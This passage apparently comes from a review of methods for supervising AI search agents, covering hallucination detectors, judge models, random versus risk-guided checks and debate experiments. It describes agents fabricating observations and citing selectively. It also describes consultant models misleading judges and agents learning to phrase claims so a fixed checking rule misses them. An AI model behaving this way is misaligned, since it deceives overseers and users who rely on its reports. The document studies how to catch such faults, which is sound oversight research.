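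Some detectors also use signs in the text itself. *Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment* (2025) studies systems that retrieve a network of linked facts. Its detector measures whether the model's attention concentrates on the shortest path through these facts and whether the model's internal states drift away from them. It also uses a few simple statistics on the answer's wording, which correlate with the risk of hallucination. A reasoning-only supervisor could compute statistics like these, but they would not help with the bridge pair, where the wording is the same.

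### Comparing confidence with the evidence

An agent's uncertainty is easier to interpret if the supervisor knows how clear the evidence was. Hesitation is reasonable when the search results conflict but suspicious when they all agree. *Deep Search with Hierarchical Meta-Cognitive Monitoring Inspired by Cognitive Neuroscience* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes DS-MCM, a supervisor based on comparing the agent's uncertainty with the clarity of the evidence.

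After each search, DS-MCM groups the top five documents into clusters with similar meanings. If pᵢ is the share of the evidence in cluster i, the searching entropy is

SE = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ.

If the five documents count equally, SE (using natural logarithms) is 0 when all fall into one cluster, 0.67 when they split three to two, and 1.61 when each forms its own cluster. Reasoning entropy (RE), which measures the agent's own uncertainty, is the same kind of sum over the most likely next tokens, averaged over the agent's reasoning in that step. Computing it requires the model's token probabilities, which many supervisors cannot get.

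DS-MCM then uses steps from past successful runs to fit a straight line that predicts the reasoning entropy from the searching entropy. It flags a step when the actual value is far from the prediction:

|RE − (a·SE + b)| > 2σ,

where a and b define the line and σ is the standard deviation of the prediction errors on successful runs. If those errors follow a normal distribution, the rule also flags about 5% of the steps in successful runs.

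A flag triggers a second, slower monitor. This is a language model that reads the agent's step alongside two similar examples of past success and two of past failure, and can suggest a correction. On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of difficult searches over a fixed collection of documents, the system answered the following number of questions correctly out of a sample of 100:

| Agent | Alone | With an ordinary critic at every step | DS-MCM without searching entropy | Full DS-MCM |
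|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 51 | 55 | 57 | 62 |
| MiroThinker | 21 | 24 | 24 | 26 |
| Qwen3-30B | 5 | 22 | 25 | 29 |

Looking at the evidence added between two and five correct answers, a small difference on 100 questions. DS-MCM also lengthened runs by less than the ordinary critic did, 3% to 7% compared with 12% to 22%, because the slower monitor ran only after a flag.

The first stage uses very little evidence. It reduces five documents to a single number, which someone with the documents could compute and share without sharing anything else. The second stage uses much more, because the step it receives includes the tool's output. DS-MCM without the searching entropy is therefore still not a reasoning-only supervisor, and the column for that version does not measure how well one would do. Sun and colleagues measured whether answers were correct, so it is unclear how many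 of the flagged steps contained an unsupported report.

DS-MCM could catch a variant of the bridge error. If the second search returned pages on five unrelated companies and the agent wrote 1923 without hesitation, its confidence would be too high for such scattered evidence. The original case is harder, because an empty result has no documents to cluster and the formula gives no value. A system that recorded this as zero would treat the missing page as perfectly clear evidence, and the agent's confidence would then look normal. DS-MCM would also tend to pass an agent that confidently misread a set of consistent pages, because it compares two amounts of uncertainty, neither of which depends on whether the pages give the year the agent reports.

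### The missing comparison

No experiment seems to have compared supervisors that see only an agent's reasoning with supervisors that also read the log, using matched search runs. Such an experiment would show how often the signs in an agent's text are enough to identify an unsupported observation, and how much the log adds. Mohammadi's support-desk experiment used a similar method, but it didn't include search runs or a judge that saw only the reasoning.

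*Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026) more cleanly separates the information each judge gets. One version of its judge gets only the task description and the agent's reasoning and code. Another can look through recordings of the screens the agent worked on, but cannot see its reasoning or code. The software enforces these limits, rather than relying on the judge to follow instructions. The judges assess whether an agent's actions were harmful, but researchers could use the same design to test grounding.

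Bronder's experiments include matched runs that could serve as a start. For each of the 33 cases in which Qwen had made an unsupported claim, he restored the exact state of the conversation and added a tool response in three versions that differed by a single character. One version contradicted the claim, one supported it, and one gave no value.

| Tool response | Original claim kept | Original claim withdrawn |
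|---|---|---|
| Contradicts the claim | 0 | 33 |
| Supports the claim | 33 | 0 |
| Gives no value | 33 | 0 |

The last two rows resemble the bridge pair. In one, the agent receives evidence for its answer. In the other, a lookup returns nothing useful, but the agent still presents the answer as established. The final claims were the same in all 33 pairs, so a supervisor that read only those claims would have scored zero on paired discrimination. The model produced these matching answers itself, whereas Mohammadi produced his by editing runs.

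This doesn't show how often agents behave this way in general, because Bronder selected cases in which the model had already committed to an answer. The model's reasoning may also have contained signs that the observation was unsupported, even where its answer did not. In Emma's case, the first response contained a contradiction that a careful reader could have caught. In six of the 34 traces he reviewed, Bronder found that the model stated the likely result of the lookup it had not made, although he treats that count as exploratory because he did not keep a full record of how he classified the traces. To test whether reasoning-only supervision works on such pairs, someone would have to give a supervisor the reasoning from both continuations without the tool responses and count how often it flags the unsupported one.

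## How well judges use the evidence when they have it

A supervisor that can read the log has enough information to tell the faulty bridge run from its twin, but it may still fail to. The step judge in Mohammadi's support-desk experiment had the full log and still passed most of the invented promises. If such failures are common, giving a supervisor the documents solves only part of the problem. To find out how common they are, researchers have to separate errors caused by missing evidence from errors a judge makes despite having it.

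### Unsupported claims that get past the judge

*GroundedGEO* (Xia, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studied shopping search, where a language model ranks products by their descriptions. Sellers write the descriptions, so they can add any claim that makes a product look relevant. For each of 50 queries, the researchers wrote several versions of one product's description. One version gave only basic facts, another added claims supported by an evidence packet, and a third added similar claims that the packet didn't support. The packets contained product listings, customer reviews and entries from certification registers.

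The ranking models saw the descriptions but not the packets. Qwen2.5-7B moved a product up by an average of 0.26 to 0.37 places out of five when its description contained unsupported claims instead of only basic facts. Supported claims did not significantly improve a product's rank. The effect of unsupported claims was weaker in a second model and absent in a third, so it isn't a general property of language models.

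Xia and colleagues then added a step that uses the packet to correct the ranking. If s₀ is a description's relevance score out of 100, and U is the share of its relevant claims that have no support in the packet, the corrected score is

s = s₀ − λU.

They set λ to 40, so a description loses 40 points if all its relevant claims lack support. At first they used the labels they had assigned when they wrote the claims. With the correction, products with unsupported claims reached the top three 43% of the time, down from 65%, while products with supported claims stayed at 75%. When they added records backing the unsupported claims to the packet, the 43% rate returned to 65%, although the descriptions had not changed. A judge that reads only the description could not respond to that change, for the same reason that a reasoning-only supervisor cannot separate the bridge pair.

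In practice, nobody has such labels in advance, so a judge must produce them by comparing each claim with the packet. Xia and colleagues tested three language models on this task, using 370 claims from ten of the queries. Two people had also labelled these claims and found 166 unsupported.

| Judge | Unsupported claims flagged | Claims recorded in the packet but flagged anyway |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Flash | 27% | 1% |
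| Qwen3.6-35B | 55% | 4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 82% | 4% |

All three judges accepted unsupported claims too readily. The best one passed 30 of the 166. DeepSeek-Flash passed 121, labeling 92 as having some support and 29 as impossible to verify. Xia and colleagues suggest that the judges may have accepted plausible claims without finding them in the packet, although the error rates alone cannot establish this.

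None of the judges reached the reliability that Xia and colleagues had required beforehand. That test was demanding because judges had to sort claims into five categories, whereas the correction depends only on whether a judge flags a claim. With the best judge's labels, the correction achieved 79% of the reduction for ordinary unsupported claims that it had achieved with the known labels, and it did not push down any honest descriptions.

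The human labels may also be unreliable. On the ten queries, using them in the correction cut the top-three rate of the plain descriptions from 70% to 40%, because the annotators had marked five basic claims about the products' identity as unsupported. Xia and colleagues have not settled whether the annotators made mistakes or applied a stricter standard of evidence, so the judges' exact error rates are also uncertain.

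### When the judge's evidence is incomplete

A judge can also make a mistake because its packet lacks a document that would have supported the claim. To measure this, Xia and colleagues started with descriptions whose added claims all had support, then removed the supporting records in stages without changing the descriptions.

| Supported claims whose record they removed | Products with these claims in the top three |
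|---|---|
| 0% | 75% |
| 25% | 71% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 53% |
| 100% | 45% |

When every record was missing, the honest descriptions did almost as badly as those with unsupported claims, which stayed at 43%. This experiment used the known labels and changed them only where a record was missing, so a perfect judge would have produced the same result.

The same thing could happen in the twin of the bridge run if the agent read the company's page and correctly reported 1923, but the supervisor's copy of the log lacked that page. The claim would be grounded in what the agent retrieved, and may well be true, but the supervisor would have no evidence for it and should flag it. A more careful supervisor would make the same mistake, because the only way to prevent it is to restore the missing page.

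Zhan and colleagues reduce this problem by checking claims in two rounds. In the first, they compare each claim in the final report with the documents it cites. If those documents do not support it, they search everything the agent retrieved, to separate misattributions from fabrications. For claims from earlier stages of the run, the first round already covers everything the agent retrieved. If such a claim fails, they compare it with earlier claims that passed, so that they do not count an agent's reflection on its own findings as a fabrication.

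They applied this procedure to six research agents and found the following rates among all claims:

| Agent | Fabricated | Misattributed |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% |
| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% |
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% |
| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% |

Depending on the agent, between 34% and 67% of the faulty claims were supported by a document they didn't cite. A supervisor that opened only the cited documents could not have told these claims apart from fabricated ones.

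The rates are higher than a typical user would encounter. Zhan and colleagues chose 75 of their 100 questions because two other agents had hallucinated most on them, and altered the other 25 so that they had no answer. The rates may also count some grounded claims as fabrications, because they reconstructed the commercial agents' runs from what the web interfaces displayed. If an interface left out a page that the agent had read, a claim from that page would seem to have no source.

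The checker also makes mistakes. On standard tests, it was 95.2% accurate on claims about Wikipedia and 87.3% accurate on scientific claims. Its error rate on scientific claims, nearly 13%, is about as large as the fabrication rates in the table, so a difference of a few points between two agents is weak evidence that one fabricates less than the other.

### How often two checkers agree

Two checkers can read the same evidence and reach quite different totals. Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, audited Reddit Answers, a search feature that writes an answer from users' comments, quotes some of them and lists its sources. They divided a sample of answers into 2,000 claims and compared each claim with three sets of comments. The first set contained the comments that the answer quoted, and the second those that it listed but did not quote. For the third, they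 took the comments in the same threads that the answer had not shown to the user and selected the eight most similar to the claim.

Two models checked every claim. MiniCheck, which was built for this kind of work, found no support in any of the three sets for 28.8% of the claims. GPT-4o-mini, a general-purpose model, found none for 11.0%. Both models found no support for 8.7% of the claims, and at least one found none for 31.1%.

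To measure agreement, Goyal and colleagues use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two checkers would reach by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of claims on which they agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The totals above provide an example. The checkers both rejected 8.7% of the claims and both accepted 68.9%, so pₒ is 0.776. Two checkers that rejected claims at random, at the same rates as these, would agree on 0.288 × 0.110 + 0.712 × 0.890 = 0.665 of them. Kappa is therefore about 0.33, even though the checkers agreed on more than three quarters of the claims.

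Goyal and colleagues report a kappa of 0.42 for the quoted comments, usually considered moderate agreement, and only 0.09 for the comments that the answer did not show. Kappa tends to be low when one verdict is much more common than the other, which may account for part of the drop. The unshown comments are probably also harder to judge, because a comment can resemble a claim without supporting it. Goyal and colleagues point out that automatic checkers often disagree about heavily paraphrased claims and claims whose support is spread over several passages, both of which are common in Reddit Answers.

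They conclude that the true rate of unsupported claims cannot be determined from these results. It could even be lower than the 8.7% on which both checkers agree, because both could be wrong about the same claim. The ranking of subjects may be more reliable than the totals, since both checkers found the most unsupported claims in answers about personal finance (37.5% and 13.5%).

A supervisor can still use the disagreement. The checkers gave different verdicts on 22.4% of the claims, or about 450, and a person could review those first. This would not catch an unsupported claim that both checkers accepted.

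### Judges that gather their own evidence

*AJ-Bench* compares judges that only read a record of an agent's work with judges that can also use tools to check it. Its 155 tasks cover web search, data systems and office documents. Judges with tools can open web pages, inspect files, query the database or examine a restored copy of the agent's computer. In the search tasks, the record contains only the agent's report and its links, so a judge without tools can't see the agent's reasoning or the linked pages.

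Access to the environment raised the average F1 score by about 13 points for both models in the main comparison, from 59.0 to 72.4 for GPT-5-mini and from 64.5 to 77.3 for DeepSeek-V3.2. But F1 is a poor guide here because it rewards leniency. The error rates in *AJ-Bench* imply that about two thirds of the answers in the "deep search" tasks were correct, so a judge that passed every answer would score about 80. Eight of the thirteen judges without tools scored between 80 and 82 on these tasks, hardly better than if they had passed every answer.

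A more informative measure is the gap between a judge's flag rates on failed and successful work, which is like paired discrimination but without matched runs. The error rates give these values:

| Task | GPT-5-mini, no tools | GPT-5-mini, tools | DeepSeek-V3.2, no tools | DeepSeek-V3.2, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide search | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Deep search | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
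| Files | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| Database | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Presentations | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| Text documents | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Spreadsheets | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.60 |

Access helped in every case, generally most with office documents, where a judge can inspect the finished product directly. In search, even the better result was below 0.5. With tools, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrongly rejected 17% of the correct answers on deep search instead of 49%, but it accepted 36% of the wrong ones instead of 21%. This was an improvement overall, but a supervisor whose main job is to stop unsupported claims would have let more of them through.

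Most of the remaining errors came from how the judge used the evidence. When DeepSeek-V3.2 misjudged a deep search answer, it had the correct evidence but drew the wrong conclusion in about 54% of cases, and it misread what the tool returned in about 40%. It failed to use a tool or picked the wrong one in only about 6%. Some of the misreadings may have come from the judge reading summaries of long web pages instead of the full text. The same model wrote those summaries and could have omitted or changed details.

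In one of the file tasks, the agent had to move every file with duplicate content to another folder, but it left one copy of each in place. The judge correctly identified all seven pairs of duplicates and considered the strict reading of the instruction, but passed the run because it found the agent's looser reading defensible. In another task, the agent was supposed to fix a bug in a program and made an unrelated change instead. The judge had access to the whole file, but it spent its effort following the agent's change through the code and never examined the line that contained the bug.

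Giving DeepSeek-V3.2 more turns to use its tools raised its scores in all the areas tested, especially when it had started with very few.

### Complete evidence and a wrong verdict

A system's overall accuracy does not show whether it failed to find the evidence or failed to use it. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, separated the two by following the evidence through a fact-checking system. They divided the work into retrieval, search control (deciding what to search for and when to stop), selection of the passages the judge reads, and judgement. A program then checks the judge's verdict against a set of rules.

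A single open model with 9 billion parameters checked 293 claims, some about Wikipedia and some from real-world disputes. In the first condition, the system searched small collections containing only passages from the evidence human annotators had used. A single search found all the necessary evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. More elaborate search methods used two to nine times as many model calls and brought no consistent gain.

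The system nevertheless answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the evidence clearly supported or refuted. In 33 of these cases, the judge had received all the evidence. It abstained in 15 of them, and in the other 18 it reached a definite verdict that the rules overturned.

The main rule is that the judge can call a claim supported or refuted only if it has marked at least one passage as pointing the same way, with a confidence of 0.6 or more. Another rule requires the judge to confirm that the evidence covers the claim before calling the claim supported. If a verdict breaks a rule, the program replaces it with "not enough information".

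One example concerned the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The system found a sentence stating that the holiday honours those contributions. The judge correctly reasoned that the claim was refuted and marked the passage as refuting it, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. Because no passage backed this verdict, the program changed it to "not enough information". The rule had detected a real inconsistency, but the new verdict was also wrong.

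On the real-world claims, the rules lowered accuracy by six points to 65.0%. Like the small model, ten judges from eight model families also abstained or lost verdicts to the rules when Pavlíček and colleagues gave them identical passages. The researchers did not check whether these passages were sufficient, so some of the abstentions may have been correct.

In the second condition, the system searched full collections, including about twenty million Wikipedia passages. Its accuracy with a single search fell by 17 to 29 points, and none of the more elaborate search methods made up the loss. Poor use of evidence therefore explained most of the false "not enough information" verdicts when the evidence was easy to find, but missing evidence became a serious problem when the system had to search full collections.

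### Verdicts of insufficient evidence

Other research suggests that judges often misjudge whether they have enough evidence. Pavlíček and colleagues cite work by Joren and colleagues in which small models abstained or answered wrongly even when they had sufficient evidence, while large models tended to answer when they should have abstained. Pavlíček and colleagues also report that no system in a recent fact-checking competition scored above 0.1 on claims with insufficient or conflicting evidence. Similarly, most of the models that Zhu and Pu tested on identical logs named a cause that the logs could not establish.

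A model that answers too readily is a problem for a supervisor, because many ungrounded claims are plausible and nothing in the log contradicts them. For example, the empty search result in the faulty bridge run does not show that the company was founded in some other year, so a judge that looks only for contradictions will find none and may pass the claim.

A verdict of insufficient evidence means different things depending on whether the record is complete. A fact-checker who reaches it still doesn't know whether the claim is true, but a supervisor with the whole log can conclude that the claim is ungrounded, because nothing the agent retrieved supports it. This is why Xia and colleagues counted DeepSeek-Flash's 29 "unverifiable" verdicts as misses. If part of the log may be missing, the supervisor should look for it before blaming the agent. With each such verdict, the supervisor therefore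 needs to record whether the log it searched was complete. Xia and colleagues make a similar recommendation for shopping search, where an honest seller should not lose its ranking because someone assembled the evidence packet badly.

### Which errors better checking can prevent

A developer can find out why a judge erred by giving it the decisive passage and asking again. If the verdict becomes correct, the judge had lacked access, but if it stays wrong, the judge checked poorly and more access would not have helped. By this test, missing evidence was the problem for the ranking model that never saw a packet and for the honest sellers whose records had disappeared. Poor checking caused most of the 33 false "not enough information" verdicts and most of the roughly 94% of DeepSeek-V3.2's deep search errors that involved no mistake in choosing tools. The ratio of access errors to checking errors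 depends on how hard the evidence is to find, so there is no general figure.

The choice of judge had the largest effect on how well claims were checked. On the same packets, judges caught between 27% and 82% of unsupported claims, with almost no difference in false alarms. A model with a good reputation may still do poorly at this, so developers should test it on a mix of claims they already know to be supported or unsupported.

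Giving the judge one claim at a time, with the passage that is supposed to support it, probably also helps. The two Reddit checkers agreed much more on comments that the answer had quoted than on comments it had not shown, although the two sets of comments also differed in other ways. Isolated checkers such as Sauron's go further and hide the investigator's reasoning.

Rules that reject a verdict without an adequate passage help find errors, but the program should not treat the rejection as a verdict. In the Labor Day case, the program could have returned the inconsistency to the judge and asked for a new answer. Pavlíček and colleagues' results show the harm from automatic replacement, but they don't show how many of the 18 overturned verdicts a second attempt would have saved.

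## Who chooses the evidence to be checked, and how much is enough

Judges probably do best when given one claim at a time and the passage needed to check it, but somebody has to choose the claim and find the passage. A supervisor that can make only ten checks on a report of forty claims could pick claims at random, follow a rule about which claims are risky, let the agent supply the evidence, or have a second agent argue against the first. These methods differ in how much the selector has to read and how easily the agent's faults can go undetected.

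### Evidence chosen by the agent under review

The agent itself can select the evidence with the least extra work, because it has already read the documents. *WebGPT* (2021) describes an early example, a language model with a text-based web browser. While browsing, the model extracted passages as references for its answer, so that the people rating the answer could judge its accuracy without researching the question themselves. In GopherCite, the system in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022), a program confirmed that each quotation was verbatim from its source, and human raters decided whether the quotation supported the answer. The developers used the ratings to train a reward model, which ranked candidate answers, served as a training target, and let the system decline to answer when its confidence was low.

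The program catches invented quotations and the raters catch irrelevant ones, but neither detects what the agent left out. Suppose the agent in the twin run also retrieved a trade register that gives 1932 as the company's founding year, but quoted only the company's own page. The quotation is genuine and supports 1923, so the claim is grounded. This is selective citation, in which every quotation is real but contrary evidence is omitted. If the agent added that "the sources agree on 1923", that statement would be unsupported. Checking the agent's quotations would not reveal this, because the statement is about everything the agent retrieved. The supervisor would have to search the log for other years.

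Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, measured how much harm this can do. A judge chose between two answers to a question about a short story without reading the story. In one condition, called consultancy, the judge questioned a single expert who had read the story and had to defend one of the answers, which was wrong half the time. The expert could show excerpts, which the software highlighted as verbatim, so the expert could not forge evidence. With human experts, judges chose the right answer in 74% of sessions, but they chose the wrong answer in 40% of the sessions where the expert defended it.

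In 52% of the mistaken sessions, the judge never got the key evidence from the expert. This share is rough because there were only about 25 mistaken sessions, judging from the reported percentages. Revealing more of the story did not solve the problem, since consultants revealed 5.8% of it on average, more than the experts in the debates described below, yet judges did better in the debates. Careful questioning sometimes brought out the right passage, but Michael and colleagues expect this to become harder when the question draws on more material or the expert is better at hiding things.

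An agent can also mislead a judge without trying to. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested a version in which the consultant, a language model, defended the answer it had chosen. On questions about an article that the judge couldn't see, the consultant chose correctly 88% of the time. The judges were about equally convinced whether or not the consultant's answer was correct, so their verdicts added little to its accuracy.

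### Random checks

A supervisor can avoid depending on the agent's choices by drawing claims at random. Let a report contain N claims, K of them unsupported, and let the supervisor check n. The first draw misses all the unsupported claims with probability (N − K)/N, the second with probability (N − K − 1)/(N − 1) if the first has missed, and so on. The probability of catching at least one is therefore

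P = 1 − ∏ᵢ (N − K − i)/(N − i), for i from 0 to n − 1.

If 2 of 40 claims are unsupported, the chance of finding at least one of them by checking n claims at random is 1 − (40 − n)(39 − n)/(40 × 39). For ten checks, the chance is 1 − (30 × 29)/(40 × 39), or 44%.

This assumes that the checker recognises every unsupported claim it examines. A checker that recognises only 80% of them will sometimes pass one. Ten draws include neither of the two unsupported claims with probability 0.558, exactly one with probability 0.385, and both with probability 0.058. The checker finds nothing with probability 0.558 + 0.385 × 0.2 + 0.058 × 0.2² = 0.637, so its chance of catching at least one falls to 36%.

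| Claims checked, out of 40 | Chance of catching at least one, perfect checker | Same, for a checker that recognises 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24% | 19% |
| 10 | 44% | 36% |
| 20 | 76% | 64% |
| 31 | 95% | 86% |
| 40 | 100% | 96% |

Random checks are therefore a poor way to establish that a single report is free of faults. Even a perfect checker would need to examine 31 of the 40 claims to have a 95% chance of finding a fault. The judges that Xia and colleagues tested on product descriptions recognised between 27% and 82% of unsupported claims. A judge that recognised 27% would have only a 13% chance of finding a fault in ten checks.

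A supervisor that catches one unsupported claim may still miss others. Ten perfect checks find an average of 0.5 unsupported claims per report, so a supervisor that deletes only what it finds leaves an average of 1.5 behind. It would do better to check the rest of the report whenever it finds one. But then every false alarm also triggers a check of the rest of the report. If the checker wrongly flags 2% of grounded claims, ten checks will produce at least one false alarm in 18% of reports that contain no unsupported claims.

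Random checks are much better at measuring an agent's habits over many reports. If a steady share p of its claims is unsupported, n independent checks all miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, the supervisor needs

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

At a rate of 5%, this gives 59 checks by a perfect checker, or 74 by one that recognises 80% of unsupported claims. At a rate of 1%, it gives 299 checks by a perfect checker. These numbers don't depend on how many reports the agent has written. The supervisor should spread the checks over many runs, however, because one failed search can leave several claims in the same report unsupported. If 59 perfect checks find no unsupported claims, the rate is probably below 5%, although any particular report may still contain a fabrication.

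The draw has to happen after the agent has finished writing, so that the agent cannot know which claims will be checked. Someone other than the agent also has to divide the report into claims, because the agent could leave out the doubtful ones.

Even then, sampling the claims does not reveal selective citation, because a passage the agent left out is not among them. The supervisor can instead sample the retrieved documents and look for anything that contradicts the answer. The same formula applies. If the agent retrieved 40 pages and 2 of them contradict the answer, opening 10 at random has a 44% chance of finding at least one of the 2.

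### Checks guided by risk

A supervisor often has some idea of where the faults are. Suppose a rule selects a share g of all claims for checking, including a share r of the unsupported ones. If a share p of all claims is unsupported, each check under the rule finds an unsupported claim with probability p·r/g, compared with p for a random check. The rule does better than random checking when r is greater than g, that is, when unsupported claims are more common among the selected claims than in the report as a whole.

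In Sethi and colleagues' experiment with failed tools, checking only the cases where the tool had blacked out the value would have found about three times as many misreports per check as checking cases at random. Checking cases with an explicit error would have found none. A program can select cases this way using only the kind of response each call produced, which it can read from the log without showing the supervisor any documents.

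The agent's wording provides less information, but it may still help a supervisor choose which claims to check, even when it is too weak a signal to justify rejecting a claim. In the earlier example with a total variation distance of 0.1, the bound implies that a wording-based rule selecting 10 of the 40 claims can include at most 34.5% of the unsupported ones, compared with 25% by chance. The rule could find up to 38% more unsupported claims with the same number of checks.

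Rules for choosing which claims to check can also direct a supervisor to the wrong ones. In Abbas and colleagues' experiment, the four larger models cited a passage for at least 89% of the claims they had answered from memory, so a supervisor following the reasonable rule of checking uncited claims first would have skipped nearly all of them.

A sensible rule for choosing which claims to check considers both how likely a claim is to be unsupported and how much harm it would do if it were. In the bridge example, the whole answer depends on the founding year, so a supervisor with only one check should use it on that year, even if a remark about the bridge's paintwork is more likely to be invented. Such a rule may be a better choice than random checks even if it catches fewer faults.

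The main weakness of a fixed rule is that the supervisor never checks the claims the rule doesn't select. If training rewards an agent for passing the checks, the agent can learn to make unsupported claims of the kind the rule misses, without any plan to deceive. For example, if the rule selects exact figures without links, the agent may start adding a link to every figure or writing "in the early 1920s" instead of 1923. The rule would then select fewer of the unsupported claims, and the supervisor might mistake the falling number of faults found for improvement.

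Keeping some of the checks random guards against this. Suppose the supervisor uses seven of its ten checks on the claims that the rule ranks highest and draws the other three at random from the remaining 33. If the rule ranks both unsupported claims below the top ten, a perfect checker finds at least one of them 18% of the time, but would never find either if all ten checks followed the rule. The random checks also test the rule itself. If they find unsupported claims as often as the targeted checks do, the rule has stopped helping, although establishing this takes many reports with only three random checks in each.

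### An opponent that has read the text

Selective citation is harder if somebody else has a reason to find the missing passage. In a debate, two agents defend opposite answers, and each can show the judge what the other left out. Several researchers have tested this with debaters who read a text that the judge never sees. The debaters can support their arguments with quotations, which software checks against the text. Most of the questions come from QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long texts, and the judge chooses between two answers.

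Michael and colleagues used human debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team, and human judges. Each debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation. The judge could ask questions and decide when to stop, but lost a few points for each extra round. Judges usually began near even odds. After a debate, they chose correctly 84% of the time, ten percentage points more than in consultancy.

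In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), the debaters were copies of GPT-4-Turbo. A second model chose the most persuasive of 16 drafts for each turn. A tool labelled each quotation as verified or unverified, and the judges, some of them people and others language models, were told to trust only the verified ones.

| Experiment | Judge | Unaided | Consultancy | Debate | With the text |
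|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human experts | People | About 50% | 74% | 84% | About 92.5% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 as expert | People | About 50% | 80% | 78% | About 92.5% |
| Khan and colleagues | People | 60% | 78% | 88% | At least 89% |
| Khan and colleagues | Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

Michael and colleagues ran no separate test without experts, so their unaided figures reflect the judges' starting odds. For people with the text, they estimated 92.5% from their debaters' ratings of whether the official answers were correct. Khan and colleagues took their corresponding figure, 89%, from the accuracy of earlier readers.

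To measure how much of the missing access a method makes up for, Khan and colleagues calculate

gap recovered = (accuracy with the method − unaided accuracy) / (accuracy with the text − unaided accuracy).

When language models are the judges, debate recovers about 60% of the gap. Consultancy recovers about 13%, calculated from the figures in the table. The same formula gives about 80% for the human debates. Judges in those debates saw only 3.5% of the story on average, so a judge can do without most of a text if somebody picks the right excerpts. But two people had to read the whole story to find those excerpts, so debate reduces the supervisor's reading without reducing the total.

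Kenton and colleagues repeated the comparison on nine tasks and hid an article from the judge in three of them. On these three, every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest, was more accurate with debate than with consultancy or unaided. Gemma 7B did no better with debate than unaided. All the judges did best when they read the article. A supervisor that can read the documents should therefore probably do so, and keep debate for material that is too long or too confidential.

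The result also depends on the debaters' skill. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much as the human debaters, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. This may be why Michael and colleagues found no advantage for debate when GPT-4 was the debater. In 46% of the human debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the debater with the right answer had failed to use an important piece of evidence. When Khan and colleagues made their models more persuasive, judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. An agent that gets better at arguing is therefore more dangerous when it is the only source of evidence, but may be more useful when it faces an equally good opponent.

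In the version of the bridge example with the trade register, an opponent could quote the entry that gives 1932. In the original faulty run, the search returned nothing, so the opponent has no contrary passage to quote and can only point to the empty log entry and challenge the agent to produce a quotation. This works if the supervisor places the burden of proof on the agent and can check the entry, either directly or with a program. The opponent must also have read the log, since the agent's reasoning is the same in the faulty run and its twin.

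Assigning an opponent also addresses the main failure in Reasoning Court, where the judge almost never rejected a wrong answer that both agents agreed on. An assigned opponent always disagrees, even if it would have given the same answer. But it also disagrees when the agent is right, so the supervisor learns nothing from the disagreement and has to rely on the evidence each side produces.

### More evidence or better judgement

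Sceptics object that these experiments do not show that debate makes anyone a better judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage, which suggests that part of the gain comes from showing the judge evidence. One of Khan and colleagues' own tests supports this. Judges were least accurate with arguments alone, more accurate with arguments and quotations, and most accurate with quotations alone, because free text gave the debater with the wrong answer more room to persuade. Kenton and colleagues also conclude that verified quotations contributed more than argument, and they doubt that people supervising much more capable systems will be able to verify evidence so easily.

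This objection matters less for a supervisor that cannot see the documents, because evidence is what it lacks. But it suggests a simpler design, in which each side submits quotations and the supervisor reads no arguments. That would fit Ghafouri's finding that judges caught fewer misreported values when they saw the agent's reasoning alongside the record. However, the supervisor sometimes needs an argument to understand why two passages conflict, and a quotation without its context can mislead.

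If debate improves judgement itself, it should also help when no text is hidden from the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with claims about little-known scientific and technical developments. Judges chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The debaters had no private source text and no tool for verifying quotations.

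Human judges who heard a debate improved from 41.3% to 57.6% accuracy. Those who heard only one side went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is within the range of chance. The gain from debate is statistically significant, but accuracy started below 50% and ended not far above chance.

The results for language models were more mixed than the title suggests. The table shows how accurately they judged when no belief was planted in their instructions.

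| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

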